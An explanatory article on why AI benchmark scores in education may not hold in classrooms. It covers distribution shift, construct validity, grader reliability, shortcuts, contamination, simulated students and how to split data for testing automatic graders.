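# Do benchmark scores hold in the classroom? Distribution shift and the reliability of AI models in education

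## Benchmarks, classrooms and distribution shift

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and researchers use to compare AI models. Many benchmarks use tasks from education, such as school science questions, examination papers and tests of what teachers know about teaching. Schools and the companies that sell them software use the same models on different material, such as lesson transcripts, children's speech, handwritten work and students' answers. The models often do worse on this material than their benchmark scores suggest. Machine learning researchers discuss this problem as distribution shift, which is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it processes in use.

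Most of these models are large language models (LLMs). A developer first trains an LLM to predict the next word in a very large body of text (pretraining), and may then train it further on examples of particular tasks (fine-tuning). The user then describes the task in a written instruction (the prompt).

An LLM that does well on a written test of teaching may still be poor at rating real lessons. A test question might describe a student who adds 1/3 and 1/4 and gets 2/7, and ask the model to pick the best of four replies by the teacher. The same mistake is harder to deal with in the transcript of a fourth-grade mathematics lesson, when the model has to use a rubric to rate how well the teacher handled students' mistakes. Nobody has marked the sum as wrong, three children may be talking at once, and the teacher may respond two minutes later and refer to something on the board. In *Knowledge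 without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) gave 16 LLMs a similar task, using lessons that trained experts had already rated from video, and the models' ratings aligned poorly with the experts'.

### What a benchmark score estimates

A benchmark score is the average of a model's scores on the benchmark's n tasks, (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)/n, where sᵢ is the model's score on task i. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) treats this average as a sample estimate of a population score, which is the average the model would earn over the whole distribution of tasks that the benchmark's tasks come from.

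It is easy to confuse a model's performance on the sample of questions in a benchmark with its performance on the whole population of similar questions. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) observes that evaluators want to know how a model would do on tasks similar to those in the benchmark, but commonly report only its average on the benchmark items. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the two quantities separate names. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, explains that benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is always less certain, because another set of questions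 might have been easier or harder. In NIST's analysis of 22 LLMs, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

If a model gets 85% of the questions right on a 200-question test, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200), or about 2.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval for generalized accuracy runs from roughly 80% to 90%. That interval applies only to questions of the same sort, which lesson transcripts are not. Adding a thousand more questions to the test would narrow the interval to about two points either way, but it would tell the district nothing more about how the model rates lessons.

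Even two benchmarks for the same job can disagree. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 LLMs as judges, or automatic graders of other models' answers. One benchmark compared the judges' decisions with human experts' preferences, and the other with objectively correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on the first and twentieth on the second, so a buyer who chose it for its first ranking would have chosen badly for the second task. The drop is partly due to the models' close scores on the first benchmark, where small differences in score produced large differences in rank.

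Applying a benchmark score to a classroom requires an argument that the benchmark's tasks represent the classroom's. Educational testing calls this a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) applies the idea to AI. It holds that scores are meaningful only to the extent that the tasks represent the intended domain, and it presents its own scores as evidence of observed performance rather than of underlying competence. A model that does well on a written test of teaching may also rate lessons well, but the test score alone cannot show that it does.

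### Covariate, label and concept shift

The standard way to describe differences between two sets of data uses an input, x, and a right answer, y. In grading, x is the question and a student's answer, and y is the mark that a competent teacher would give. In transcribing speech, x is a recording and y is the words that people spoke. In reading handwriting, x is a photograph of a page and y is the text on it. In rating teaching, x is a lesson transcript and y is an expert's rating. Tutoring fits this scheme less neatly, because x is the conversation so far and several different replies may be good. The student also responds to what the model has just written, so the model's behaviour shapes its later inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) raises this difficulty for interactive uses of LLMs in general.

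Write p(x) for how often each input occurs, p(y) for how often each right answer occurs, p(y|x) for the probability of a right answer given the input, and p(x|y) for the probability of an input given its right answer. The distribution of inputs and answers together is then

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y),

and a distribution shift is any change in p(x, y). Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, and Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, divide such changes according to which factor moves.

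In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the distribution of labels for a given input, p(y|x), stays the same. This happens, for example, when a grading model developed on typed answers from fourteen-year-olds is used on answers from nine-year-olds with invented spelling, and any given answer still deserves the same mark as before.

In a label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. For example, a class that has just started a topic might get 30% of its answers right, compared with 80% in the benchmark, while correct and wrong answers each look the same as they did in the benchmark. This shift can lower a grader's accuracy. Suppose the grader recognises 95% of correct answers as correct and 70% of wrong answers as wrong. Its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70, or 90%, on the benchmark, and 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.70, or 77.5%, in the class. The grader's error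 rate on each kind of answer hasn't changed, but the class submits more wrong answers, which the grader misjudges more often. The larger share of wrong answers also changes p(x), so the inputs alone may not show which kind of shift has taken place.

In a concept shift, p(y|x) changes while p(x) stays the same. For example, if a school adopts a rubric that gives no credit without working, the bare answer "12" goes from earning full marks to earning none. When a model works from a prompt, the user can sometimes prevent this shift by adding the missing information to the input. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of how researchers test language models on new kinds of data, describes this remedy. If the teacher pastes the new rubric into the prompt, x becomes the answer plus the rubric, and the correct mark for that combination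 is the same as it was before the school changed its policy. A covariate shift remains because the combination may be unfamiliar to the model, so the teacher would still need to test whether the model follows the rubric.

The names for these shifts vary across the literature, so the formulas are a safer guide. Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in p(y|x), which Yang and colleagues and most of the sources on classrooms would call concept shift. In practice, shifts also tend to occur together. A new school can bring new phrasing, a new success rate and a new marking scheme all at once. Hupkes and colleagues call it a full shift when p(x) and p(y|x) change together.

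### A change of task

The district with the lesson transcript has a different problem from all of these. In the written test, x was a question with four options and y was the letter of the correct one. In the district's task, x is a long transcript and y is a rating. The two tasks share no inputs or answers whose frequencies could be compared. The benchmark measured whether a model could recognise good teaching in a tidy description, but the district needs a model that can find it in a transcript.

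Hupkes and colleagues treat a change of task as a kind of change in p(y|x), which is reasonable for classifying experiments. But anyone interpreting a score needs to distinguish a new task from new data for the same task. When a grader moves from one set of student answers to another, its accuracy is the same quantity on both sets, so we can measure how far it fell. When the task changes to rating lessons, there is no earlier accuracy at rating lessons to compare with. The district needs a new test because it can't get the new score by adjusting the old one.

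The boundary is not always clear. If a grader that scored well on one-sentence science answers is given history essays, it is still grading, but it now has to assess an argument instead of looking for a fact. *From Approximation to Emergence* broadens the notion of shift for similar reasons, counting the prompt style, the user's goals and the scoring rule as parts of the distribution for LLMs, along with the inputs. On that view, asking for written feedback instead of a mark is a shift, even if the students' answers are the same.

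### Out of which distribution?

Researchers call data out-of-distribution (OOD) when they differ in kind from a reference set, and in-distribution when they are of the same kind. Both terms are meaningful only if the reference set is specified. For a model used in a classroom, that set could be the pretraining data, the fine-tuning data or the benchmark.

The same lesson transcript can be in-distribution with respect to one dataset and out-of-distribution (OOD) with respect to another. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on a thousand rated fourth-grade mathematics lessons and then runs it on one more lesson from the same schools. The new transcript is in-distribution with respect to the fine-tuning data but OOD with respect to a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on teaching. Its relation to the pretraining data may be unknown. An input can also fall within a product's intended use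 and still be OOD for the model, as Hodge and colleagues illustrate with a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's intended domain, but a rare European sign with only a few training images is inside that domain and still OOD. Similarly, a school intends its grader to handle answers from a child who mixes Spanish and English, but the training data may contain hardly anything like them.

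Pretraining data are the hardest reference to use, because the developers of most leading LLMs do not publish them. Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for studies that assume a difference between training and test data without checking it. In their review of 619 experiments from 449 papers, the share of such studies had grown in recent years, and they suspect that large, often private, training collections are the main cause. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids the problem by training a language model only on simple stories without typing errors, then inserting errors into the test stories. These errors are almost certainly OOD, because the full training set is known. Outsiders cannot do this with a commercial LLM. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that take images as well as text, measures how far its material overlaps with the training data of open models, finds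 little overlap, and infers that the same is true of closed ones.

The first version of Hardy and Kim's paper called rating classroom talk an out-of-distribution task. The revised version calls it "an exceptionally uncommon task with respect to their training data". Their reasons are indirect. American privacy law restricts the publication of children's records. The anonymised transcripts in their study became public only in 2022, and Hardy and Kim say web crawlers cannot collect them. The experts' ratings and the measures of student learning are stored separately and are hard to link to the transcripts.

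These are good reasons to think that an LLM's training data rarely, if ever, includes a real lesson alongside an expert's rating of it. They are weaker reasons to think that the data includes no classroom talk at all, since books for teachers print excerpts from lessons. The later wording is therefore easier to defend, but in places the revised paper still describes classroom talk as absent from pretraining.

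Some of what a school does may also be far from a model's pretraining data, however large those data are. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, reports that large pretrained models still lose accuracy when the language, domain or task changes, and that the loss can be abrupt when the change is severe. A benchmark that resembles the pretraining data can hide this weakness.

### Two senses of reliability

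Yang and colleagues define reliability as a model's capacity to perform its intended functions "accurately, consistently, and robustly". This definition combines two properties that a school needs to distinguish. The first is consistency, which means that the model gives the same judgement when it is given the same material again. The second is dependable correctness, which means that the model's judgements are right and remain right on the school's own material. Specialists in educational testing usually mean consistency when they speak of reliability, whereas a head teacher who asks whether a grader is reliable probably means dependable correctness.

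Norman and colleagues found that AI judges can be highly consistent and still have a serious position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in a pair. They had 21 judges choose the better of two chatbot answers, labelled A and B, repeating the judgements three to five times and also swapping the order of the answers. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a test–retest reliability above 0.95, where 1 means that the verdicts never change. The same two had the strongest position bias of all 21. Norman and colleagues measure this bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons that answer A wins, so it ranges from 0 (no bias) to 0.5. The two judges scored 0.192 and 0.125, against 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures do not transfer to essay marking, because the judges were comparing chatbot answers and the stronger models mostly showed less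 bias. High consistency would still not show that a model marks essays well, since a judge can be perfectly consistent while ignoring quality, for example by always choosing answer A.

Inconsistent grading limits a model's accuracy, but consistent grading doesn't guarantee it. If a model grades 100 answers twice and gives two different marks to 30 of them, at least one mark in each of those 30 pairs is wrong. At least 30 of the 200 marks are therefore wrong, and its accuracy cannot exceed 85%. If it gives the same mark both times to all 100, its accuracy may be anything from zero to 100%. A school can therefore reject a grader for being inconsistent, but needs marks from people who know the right answers before it can accept one.

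Agreement between models cannot replace those marks. In Hardy and Kim's study, the LLMs' ratings of lessons correlated more closely with one another than with the experts' ratings, as one would expect if the models made the same mistakes in judging teaching from transcripts.

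## Why a benchmark score may not hold in a classroom

Before running any model, a school can learn a lot about a benchmark score by first comparing the benchmark with the intended job on five points: whose data the model works on, the form of the input, the task, the source of the right answers, and how people use the output. A written test of teaching knowledge is a good example, because a high score on one looks like evidence that a model can judge teaching.

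### Two tests of teaching knowledge

*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues, 2025) takes its questions from examinations that Chile's Ministry of Education sets for teachers. The researchers extracted 9,978 multiple-choice questions from 192 papers, translated them from Spanish with an LLM, removed duplicates, and had a specialist in pedagogy check the rest. The resulting Pedagogy Benchmark has 920 questions on general teaching and 223 on special educational needs. One question gives the learning objective of communicating the properties of natural objects and describes what four preschool children do. The correct answer is the girl who rubs some seeds in her hands and says "Prickly".

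The 97 models in the study scored between 28% and 89% on the general questions. Lelièvre and colleagues estimate that teachers would score about 50%, although they had only average results for whole papers to work from. They warn that the benchmark measures only knowledge, not classroom management, relationships with students or the ability to motivate them. They also did not compare the scores with those on general benchmarks, so they cannot tell how well the test separates pedagogy from general knowledge and skill at multiple-choice questions.

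*Measuring the Professional Educational Competence of Foundation Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger set called EDU 1.0. Its 10,012 questions come from exams for people entering teaching: 1,903 from the Praxis series in the United States, 4,688 from China's national teacher qualification and 3,421 from the recruitment papers of India's Kendriya Vidyalaya Sangathan schools. About 89% of the questions have a fixed answer key. The rest require written answers, including essays, interview responses and teaching demonstrations, which two LLMs mark against rubrics. Their marks agreed fairly well with those of education experts on a sample of 500 answers (weighted κ = 0.78). However, both LLMs are also among the 36 model configurations in the study, so each helped to mark its own answers.

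Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.5% on EDU 1.0, the top result. Li and colleagues treat the benchmark's examinations as proxies for some parts of professional competence, and say the scores do not directly measure classroom effectiveness or show that a model is ready for classroom use. Even the teaching demonstrations are text, with no voice, gestures or students.

### The five-point comparison

The table sets a test of this kind beside the task in Hardy and Kim's study, where LLMs rated real lessons.

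| Point | Written test of teaching knowledge | Rating a lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Whose data | Situations that examiners wrote for teachers | Talk from fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons in four US districts |
| Form of input | Usually a few sentences and a set of options | A segment of a lesson transcript |
| Task | Usually to pick the best option | To rate several aspects of the teaching on a rubric |
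| Source of right answers | Mostly the examiners' key | Trained raters who watched the lesson on video |
| Use of the output | To compare models | To give a teacher feedback, or to judge the teacher |

The two jobs differ on every point. If they differed only in the first two rows, that would be a covariate shift. A difference in the fourth row can cause a concept shift, because different judges may mark the same material differently. The third row matters most here, because a change of task means the district needs a new test.

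The fourth row is also easy to misread, because the raters watched videos but the models read transcripts. A rater may mark a lesson down because half the class is staring out of the window, which the transcript will not show. Some of the disagreement between model and rater therefore comes from missing evidence, which a better model could not supply. Automatic transcripts lose more, since they also contain recognition errors.

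How people use a model's ratings determines how much harm its errors do, though it does not change the model's accuracy. A wrong rating wastes an hour if a coach is using the ratings to decide which of 200 lessons to watch first, but it can damage a teacher's career if a district uses the ratings in appraisals.

Sometimes a benchmark closely matches the classroom task. Suppose a district wants to grade fourth-grade science answers, and the benchmark consists of fourth-grade science answers that teachers marked with the district's own rubric. The only difference may be which students wrote the answers. The district can then expect a similar score, perhaps somewhat lower, and can check this by testing the model on a modest sample of its own marked work.

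### Scarce classroom data

Privacy law probably keeps most classroom records out of training data, which is one reason to expect models to score lower on lessons. Hardy and Kim know of only two datasets that link classroom interactions to both expert ratings and measures of student learning, and one of them is not public.

Scarcity matters because of how pretraining works. A developer adjusts the model to reduce its average error over all the training text. If classroom talk makes up a share q of that text, the average error is

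L = (1 − q) L₀ + q L₁,

where L₁ is the error on classroom talk and L₀ is the error on everything else. If q were one in a million, an improvement on other text would count about a million times as much as an equal improvement on classroom talk. The model could therefore remain poor at predicting what nine-year-olds say to each other during a fractions lesson, and its average would hardly suffer.

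Outsiders cannot measure q for a leading commercial model, and a model may learn something useful from related text, such as interviews, plays and online tutoring. So scarcity is a reason to test a model on real lessons, but a school cannot use it to predict how badly the model will do.

### Shortcuts

A model can also score well by using a cue unrelated to the quality being measured, which machine learning researchers call shortcut learning. This happens because training reinforces any pattern that predicts the right answer, whether or not a teacher would accept it as a reason.

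Suppose that in a grader's training data 80% of the long answers are correct and 80% of the short ones are wrong. A grader that looked only at length would be right 80% of the time, and it would get the same score on a benchmark drawn from the same data. Now suppose a class has learned to write long answers whether or not they understand the topic. If half of their answers were correct, the same grader would be right only half the time. This covariate shift is harmful because the grader relies on length, which no longer predicts whether an answer is correct.

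Lelièvre and colleagues found that a surface feature of the questions in their benchmark biased some models. When they moved the correct answer to each of the four positions in turn, these models were less likely to choose option D, whatever answer it contained. The experiment did not show whether the letter or the last position caused the bias. The right answers in the benchmark are spread almost evenly over the four letters, so the bias barely changed the overall scores. A balanced benchmark can therefore hide a bias that would matter in a quiz where the right answer was often D.

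The evidence is weaker for lesson ratings. Hardy and Kim suggest that models may respond to fluency, emotional tone, signs of participation and other features of style that are only loosely connected with learning. They infer this from the pattern of the errors and from reading some of the failures. Confirming it would require changing one feature at a time, for example by removing the teacher's praise from a transcript and checking whether the rating falls.

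### Equal scores, different models

Two models with the same benchmark score may have learned different rules. In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the same language model 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using the same data and changing only the random elements of the training. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", which contain the same words but do not imply each other, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

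D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification, meaning that the training data and the test score do not determine which rule the model learns. In the example above, a rule based on shared words and a rule based on grammar both worked on the ordinary sentences, so the score on those sentences could not distinguish them. A school choosing between two graders that each score 90% has the same problem, and it needs test items on which a good rule and a bad rule would give different answers.

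Li and colleagues tried to build such items for teaching knowledge. They took questions that at least one of three leading models got wrong, had experts check them, and kept 1,050 as a harder subset. The spread in scores among leading models grew from 12.6 points on the full set of fixed-answer questions to 37.1 points on the subset, and the models' ranking changed.

The new order calls for some caution because the way the subset was chosen lowers the overall leader's score. The subset includes all of the leader's errors but only a sample of the other two models' errors. Part of the wider spread also comes from leaving out easy questions, which pull all scores together. Still, the result shows that a difference of one or two points near the top of the full benchmark is a poor basis for choosing a model.

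### Knowing about teaching and recognising it

A written question gives the model the important event and a few possible judgements. To rate a transcript, the model has to find the students' mistakes, connect each one with the teacher's response, decide which part of the rubric applies, and weigh the evidence from the whole segment. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed only 66% of the time. The model would still score 90% on written questions that test only the last step.

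The EDU 1.0 results show a milder version of the same gap within written examinations. Every leading model scored 2.6 to 4.1 points higher on general principles of teaching than on papers that apply those principles to a subject. Experts also sorted 150 wrong answers from each of three models by cause. Pedagogical errors, such as misjudging what a learner had misunderstood, made up 17.3% of the smallest model's errors and 52.0% of the strongest model's. The strongest model made fewer errors overall, but its pedagogical errors had fallen less than its errors of factual knowledge and perception, which had mostly gone, so the higher share does not mean that it was worse at pedagogy.

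When Li and colleagues let one model, Qwen3.6-35B, reason at length before answering, its score on Praxis mathematics rose by 26.1 points, but its score on the Chinese exam paper about principles of teaching fell by 2.1.

Lelièvre and colleagues offer two reasons to think that knowledge of teaching and good teaching practice may go together. The first is that studies of human teachers have linked pedagogical knowledge with several measures of teaching quality. This link may not hold for LLMs, because a teacher who passes the examination has usually spent years in classrooms, and that experience may account for both the knowledge and the skill. The second is that a model that behaves like a good teacher can probably answer questions about what it is doing. A buyer needs the reverse inference, from correct answers to good behavior, which this reason does not support. Lelièvre and colleagues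 did not test whether knowledge and practice go together in LLMs, and Hardy and Kim found no benefit for student learning from giving high scorers on pedagogy benchmarks more weight in a combined rating.

### Leaked questions

A score can also be too high because the model met the benchmark's questions during training, a problem known as contamination. If the model has memorised the answers to a share c of the questions and gets a share a of the others right, its score is

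s = c + (1 − c)a.

If a model has memorised 20% of the student answers in a benchmark and gets all of those right, along with 75% of the rest, it scores 80%. A school's own students will not write answers that the model has memorised, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 75% in the classroom.

Lelièvre and colleagues think their 2025 results are free of contamination because the dataset had not been published before, and the original papers were online only in Spanish, without the answers directly attached. That argument is weaker for later models, because the questions and answers have been public since the study came out. EDU 1.0 draws on past papers and published preparation materials, which developers could easily have collected, and Li and colleagues report no check for contamination. A recent model's high score on either benchmark may therefore partly reflect memorization, and the published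 results do not show how much.

Memorised questions are only one way to inflate a score. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, list several explanations for a high score on a programming benchmark. The model may have a skill that carries over to other tasks, or one limited to that kind of task. Its developers may have tuned it to the benchmark's format and workflow, perhaps without meaning to. The test items may also have leaked. These explanations apply equally well to a high score on an examination for teachers, and the score alone is not enough to tell which is right.

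### Simulated students

Researchers who develop AI tutors often use an LLM to play the student, since trials with real children are slow and expensive. The reliability of the tutor's score then depends on how closely the simulated student resembles a real one.

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, compared 11 LLMs with American students in grades 4, 8 and 12. They used 489 multiple-choice questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), 249 in mathematics and 240 in reading, for which the share of students choosing each option is public. To put models and students on one scale they used the Rasch model, in which the probability that test-taker i gets question j right is

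P = e^(θᵢ − bⱼ) / (1 + e^(θᵢ − bⱼ)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The average student has θ = 0, which is the 50th percentile.

When the models simply answered the questions, they were on average 25 to 42 percentile points away from the average student, depending on the subject and grade. When they were prompted to act as an average student of the grade, the average distance was still 15 to 31 points. The effect of that instruction varied widely between models, as these percentiles for grade 4 show.

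| Model | Mathematics, no instruction | Mathematics, told to act as a fourth-grader | Reading, no instruction | Reading, told to act as a fourth-grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-70B | 99.6 | 97.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.0 | 44.7 | 99.7 | 61.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.7 | 58.9 | 94.3 | 67.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6 | 18.5 | 98.2 | 5.2 |

LLaMA3.1-70B's performance hardly changed when it was prompted to act as an average fourth-grader. It scored at the 97.6th percentile (θ ≈ 2), which means it would have about an 88% chance of correctly answering a mathematics question that half of fourth-graders get right. Qwen2.5-7B's performance fell so far that its reading score was barely above random guessing. GPT-3.5 Turbo came close to the average in grade 4 mathematics but dropped to the 12th percentile when prompted to act as an eighth-grader. No combination of model and prompt worked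 across all subjects and grades.

These are older models, but more capable ones would not obviously solve the problem, because several of the most capable models in this group were furthest above the average student. Ekaterina Kochmar, one of the researchers, told Sparks for *How AI Simulations Match Up to Real Students* (2025) that LLMs are strongly primed to answer correctly. It is hard to make them answer incorrectly, and harder still to make them err the way a particular kind of student would.

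A simulated student could get as many answers right as a real student but make different mistakes. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, tested for this with about 1,900 real online conversations between mathematics tutors and middle-school students. They gave each model a conversation up to a certain point and compared its next turn with what the student wrote. Where the real student had made an error, prompted models made the same error only 1% to 3% of the time. Small models that the researchers had fine-tuned on real conversations did so 5% to 8% of the time.

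An exact match is a strict test, since a real student might have made a different mistake on another day, and nobody knows how high a perfect simulator would score. However, the prompted models also failed easier tests. They gave too many correct answers, and one type wrote about 11 words per turn, compared with 4 for the students. The fine-tuned models came closer to the students' style and behaviour, even though they were much smaller than GPT-4.1, which most of the prompting methods used. About 1,150 real conversations were enough for this improvement, which suggests that scarce classroom data are part of the problem.

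Unrealistic simulated students make it harder to tell good tutoring from bad. Suppose that 40% of real students solve a problem after a poor hint and 70% after a good one, while simulated students solve it 90% and 95% of the time. The good hint's advantage shrinks from 30 points to 5. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on LLM tutors, warns that inflated success rates can make weak tutoring look successful. The problem is worse when developers use the same simulator to train and test the tutor, because the tutor can then adapt to the simulator's quirks. *StudentSim* (2026) describes an attempt to make simulators more realistic by training each one on a real learner's records and testing it on other records from the same person.

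Benchmarks can also make AI tutors look worse than they would be in use. *TutorBench* (Siegel, 2025) consists of 1,500 tutoring conversations in science and mathematics. Experts wrote the opening questions and edited later turns drafted with an LLM's help. The developers kept a conversation only if at least three of five leading models scored below 50% on it. GPT-5 had the highest score, 55.65%, but this selection alone would have lowered every model's score, so the figure does not estimate how well GPT-5 handles an ordinary student's question.

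### The case for trusting the score

All of these causes concern the level of a model's score, but a school choosing between models may care more about their ranking. If the best model on the benchmark is also the best in the classroom, the school can use the benchmark to choose and accept that accuracy will be lower in practice.

Good evidence from other fields supports this view. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) measured the accuracy of many image classifiers on data like their training data and on data from a different source. The data included photographs of everyday objects, satellite images and wildlife camera pictures. When the two accuracies were plotted against each other on suitably scaled axes, the models often fell close to a straight line. The pattern held for different designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training. On this evidence, most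 of what improves a model on familiar data also improves it on unfamiliar data, and developers can narrow the gap between the two accuracies just by making better models.

Some results on education data support the same conclusion. The rankings of the 36 configurations on the American, Chinese and Indian examinations in EDU 1.0 correlate at 0.91 to 0.97, despite differences in language and curriculum. On the Pedagogy Benchmark, scores for general teaching and for special educational needs correlate at 0.94. Models are also improving quickly. The best score available at $0.10 per million tokens (the small units of text by which developers charge) rose from 50% in April 2024 to 82% in June 2025.

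Even if classroom accuracy rises in a straight line with benchmark score, a school needs the line's slope and intercept to predict classroom accuracy. For example, if classroom accuracy were 1.3 times the benchmark score minus 47 points, a model that scored 90% on the benchmark would score 70% in the classroom, and one that scored 80% would score 57%. Someone has to test several models on marked classroom material to find those two constants, and those tests would already give the school much of the evidence it wanted.

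A strong overall correlation is also a poor guide to the order of models with similar scores. The configurations in EDU 1.0 score from about 52% to 96%, and any sensible examination will rank a very weak model below a very strong one. Near the top, the order can change even between two teaching examinations. Qwen3.6 27B scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on the American papers (95.7% to 93.6%) but lower on the Indian ones (87.0% to 90.6%). The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap on either set, so chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the reversal. A school usually chooses among a few strong models, and the correlation is least informative for that choice.

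For some shifts, the linear relation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy does not hold. Miller and colleagues found a much weaker relation when models classified images of tissue from a new hospital. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) found real datasets on which the models with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. This can happen when a cue is useful in the familiar data but misleading in the new data, because the models that depend on it most gain the most accuracy on the benchmark and lose the most on the new data.

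The line also describes one task on two sets of data. When the task changes, a model with a better benchmark score can do worse. LLaMA2-13B solves 28.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, and LLaMA3.1-70B solves 95.1%. In Srivatsa and colleagues' study, both models played an average eighth-grader in mathematics. LLaMA2-13B performed at the 51st percentile and LLaMA3.1-70B at the 98th, so the weaker model was the better stand-in for the student, though only by accident.

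The encouraging correlations for education all come from comparing one written exam with another. They support using models' ranking on one country's teaching test to predict their ranking on another country's, but offer much less support for predicting how models will rank when they rate lessons.

### Separating a data shift from a change of task

If a model does badly on classroom material, the cause may be the new data, the new task or both. Researchers can find out by changing one and holding the other fixed.

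Li and colleagues compare three countries on nearly the same task. Most questions in each country are multiple choice, while the language, curriculum and examiners differ. Using only the multiple-choice questions would make the task more similar across countries, because the Indian papers, unlike the others, have no written answers.

In a programming study by Shibaev and colleagues, a change of task was enough to stop training gains from carrying over, even when the code came from the same project. They took all their material from one software project, Django, and set models three tasks: writing a missing piece of code, completing a half-written piece and repairing a broken one. Some of the models had received extra training for SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix reported problems in software. Almost half of the problems in its most widely used version come from Django, but the extra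 training brought little or no consistent gain on the three tasks. Fine-tuning a model on one of the three did not improve it on the others either. The study used fairly small models with narrow training, so its results may apply less to leading models, which developers train on a much wider range of tasks.

A district could combine the two approaches in one test of lesson rating. It would use both short written descriptions of lessons and segments of real transcripts. With each kind of material, the model would first choose the better of two examples, then rate each example separately on the rubric. Accuracy at choosing and accuracy at rating are different quantities, so the test needs a common measure, such as the share of pairs that the model puts in the same order as the experts, counting a tie as half. Random answers would score 50% in every cell. The figures below are invented.

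| | Written descriptions | Real transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two | 90% | 78% |
| Rate each one separately | 84% | 60% |

Moving across the top row changes only the data and lowers the score by 12 points. Moving down the left column changes only the task and lowers it by 6. If the two effects simply added up, the model would score 72% when rating transcripts. It scores 60%, so combining the changes lowers the score by another 12 points. A district that tested the two changes separately would have missed this additional loss.

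With 200 independent pairs in each cell, the standard error of the 12-point loss from new data is about 3.6 points, so that loss is probably real. The standard error of the 6-point loss from the new task is about 3.3 points, so the district could not be confident that this loss was more than chance. The extra 12 points are only just distinguishable from zero, because they depend on all four cells and have a standard error of about 5.6 points. If each lesson were used in many pairs, the pairs would no longer be independent, and the results would be less certain than these standard errors indicate.

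The district can use the pattern of losses to decide what to try next. If most of the loss came from the data, it could fine-tune a model on rated transcripts or give the model cleaner transcripts. If most came from the task, it could ask the model to compare lessons instead of rating each one separately. In the invented example, the model compares transcripts much better than it rates them, so a coach who only needs to know which of two lessons to watch first might still be able to use it.

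## Testing graders on unseen answers, questions and subjects

A developer can measure how much accuracy an automatic short-answer grader loses when the answers, the questions or the subject are new to it. The developer needs a collection of marked answers and a rule for splitting it into a training set, from which the grader learns, and a test set, which the developer holds back until the end.

### The ladder of splits

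The splits form a ladder, on which each step usually takes the test set further from the training data.

| Test set | What the developer holds back | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| New answers | Some of the answers to every question | Accuracy when other students answer the same questions |
| New questions | Every answer to some of the questions | Accuracy when a teacher writes new questions on the same subjects |
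| New subjects | Every question in some of the subjects | Accuracy when another department starts to use the grader |
| New schools, grades or years | Every answer from some schools, grades or years | Accuracy for students and teachers outside the training data |

To test a grader on new questions, the developer picks some questions at random and moves every answer to them into the test set. Related questions have to stay together, so part (b) of a question goes with part (a), and a reworded version of last year's question goes with the original. Otherwise the grader is trained on questions very similar to those in the test.

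When a district tests a grader at a new school, it should note whether the students answered the questions the grader was trained on or new ones. If they answered the training questions and the grader's score fell, the likely causes are how the students write and how their teachers mark. If the questions were new too, the district can't separate these causes from the effect of the questions.

### Why a random split inflates the score

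The simplest split is to shuffle all the answers and set aside a fifth of them for testing. If each question has a hundred answers, every question then appears in both the training and test sets, so the grader can use what it learned about each question in training.

Part of the difficulty with unseen questions is vocabulary. *SemEval-2013 Task 7* (Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a question about how a student separated salt from water. The reference answer is that the water evaporated, and one student wrote that it "dried up". A grader trained on enough marked answers can learn that "evaporated" and "dried" go with full marks. That helps it mark other answers to the same question, but not answers to a question about which of two minerals is harder, where a good answer mentions a scratch.

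The grader can also learn how hard each question is. Suppose that students get 90% of answers right on half of the questions and 20% right on the other half. A grader that ignored the answers, and marked everything correct on the easy questions and wrong on the hard ones, would be right 85% of the time on a random split. On new questions it would have no data on which were easy, so its best option would be to mark everything correct, and it would be right 55% of the time.

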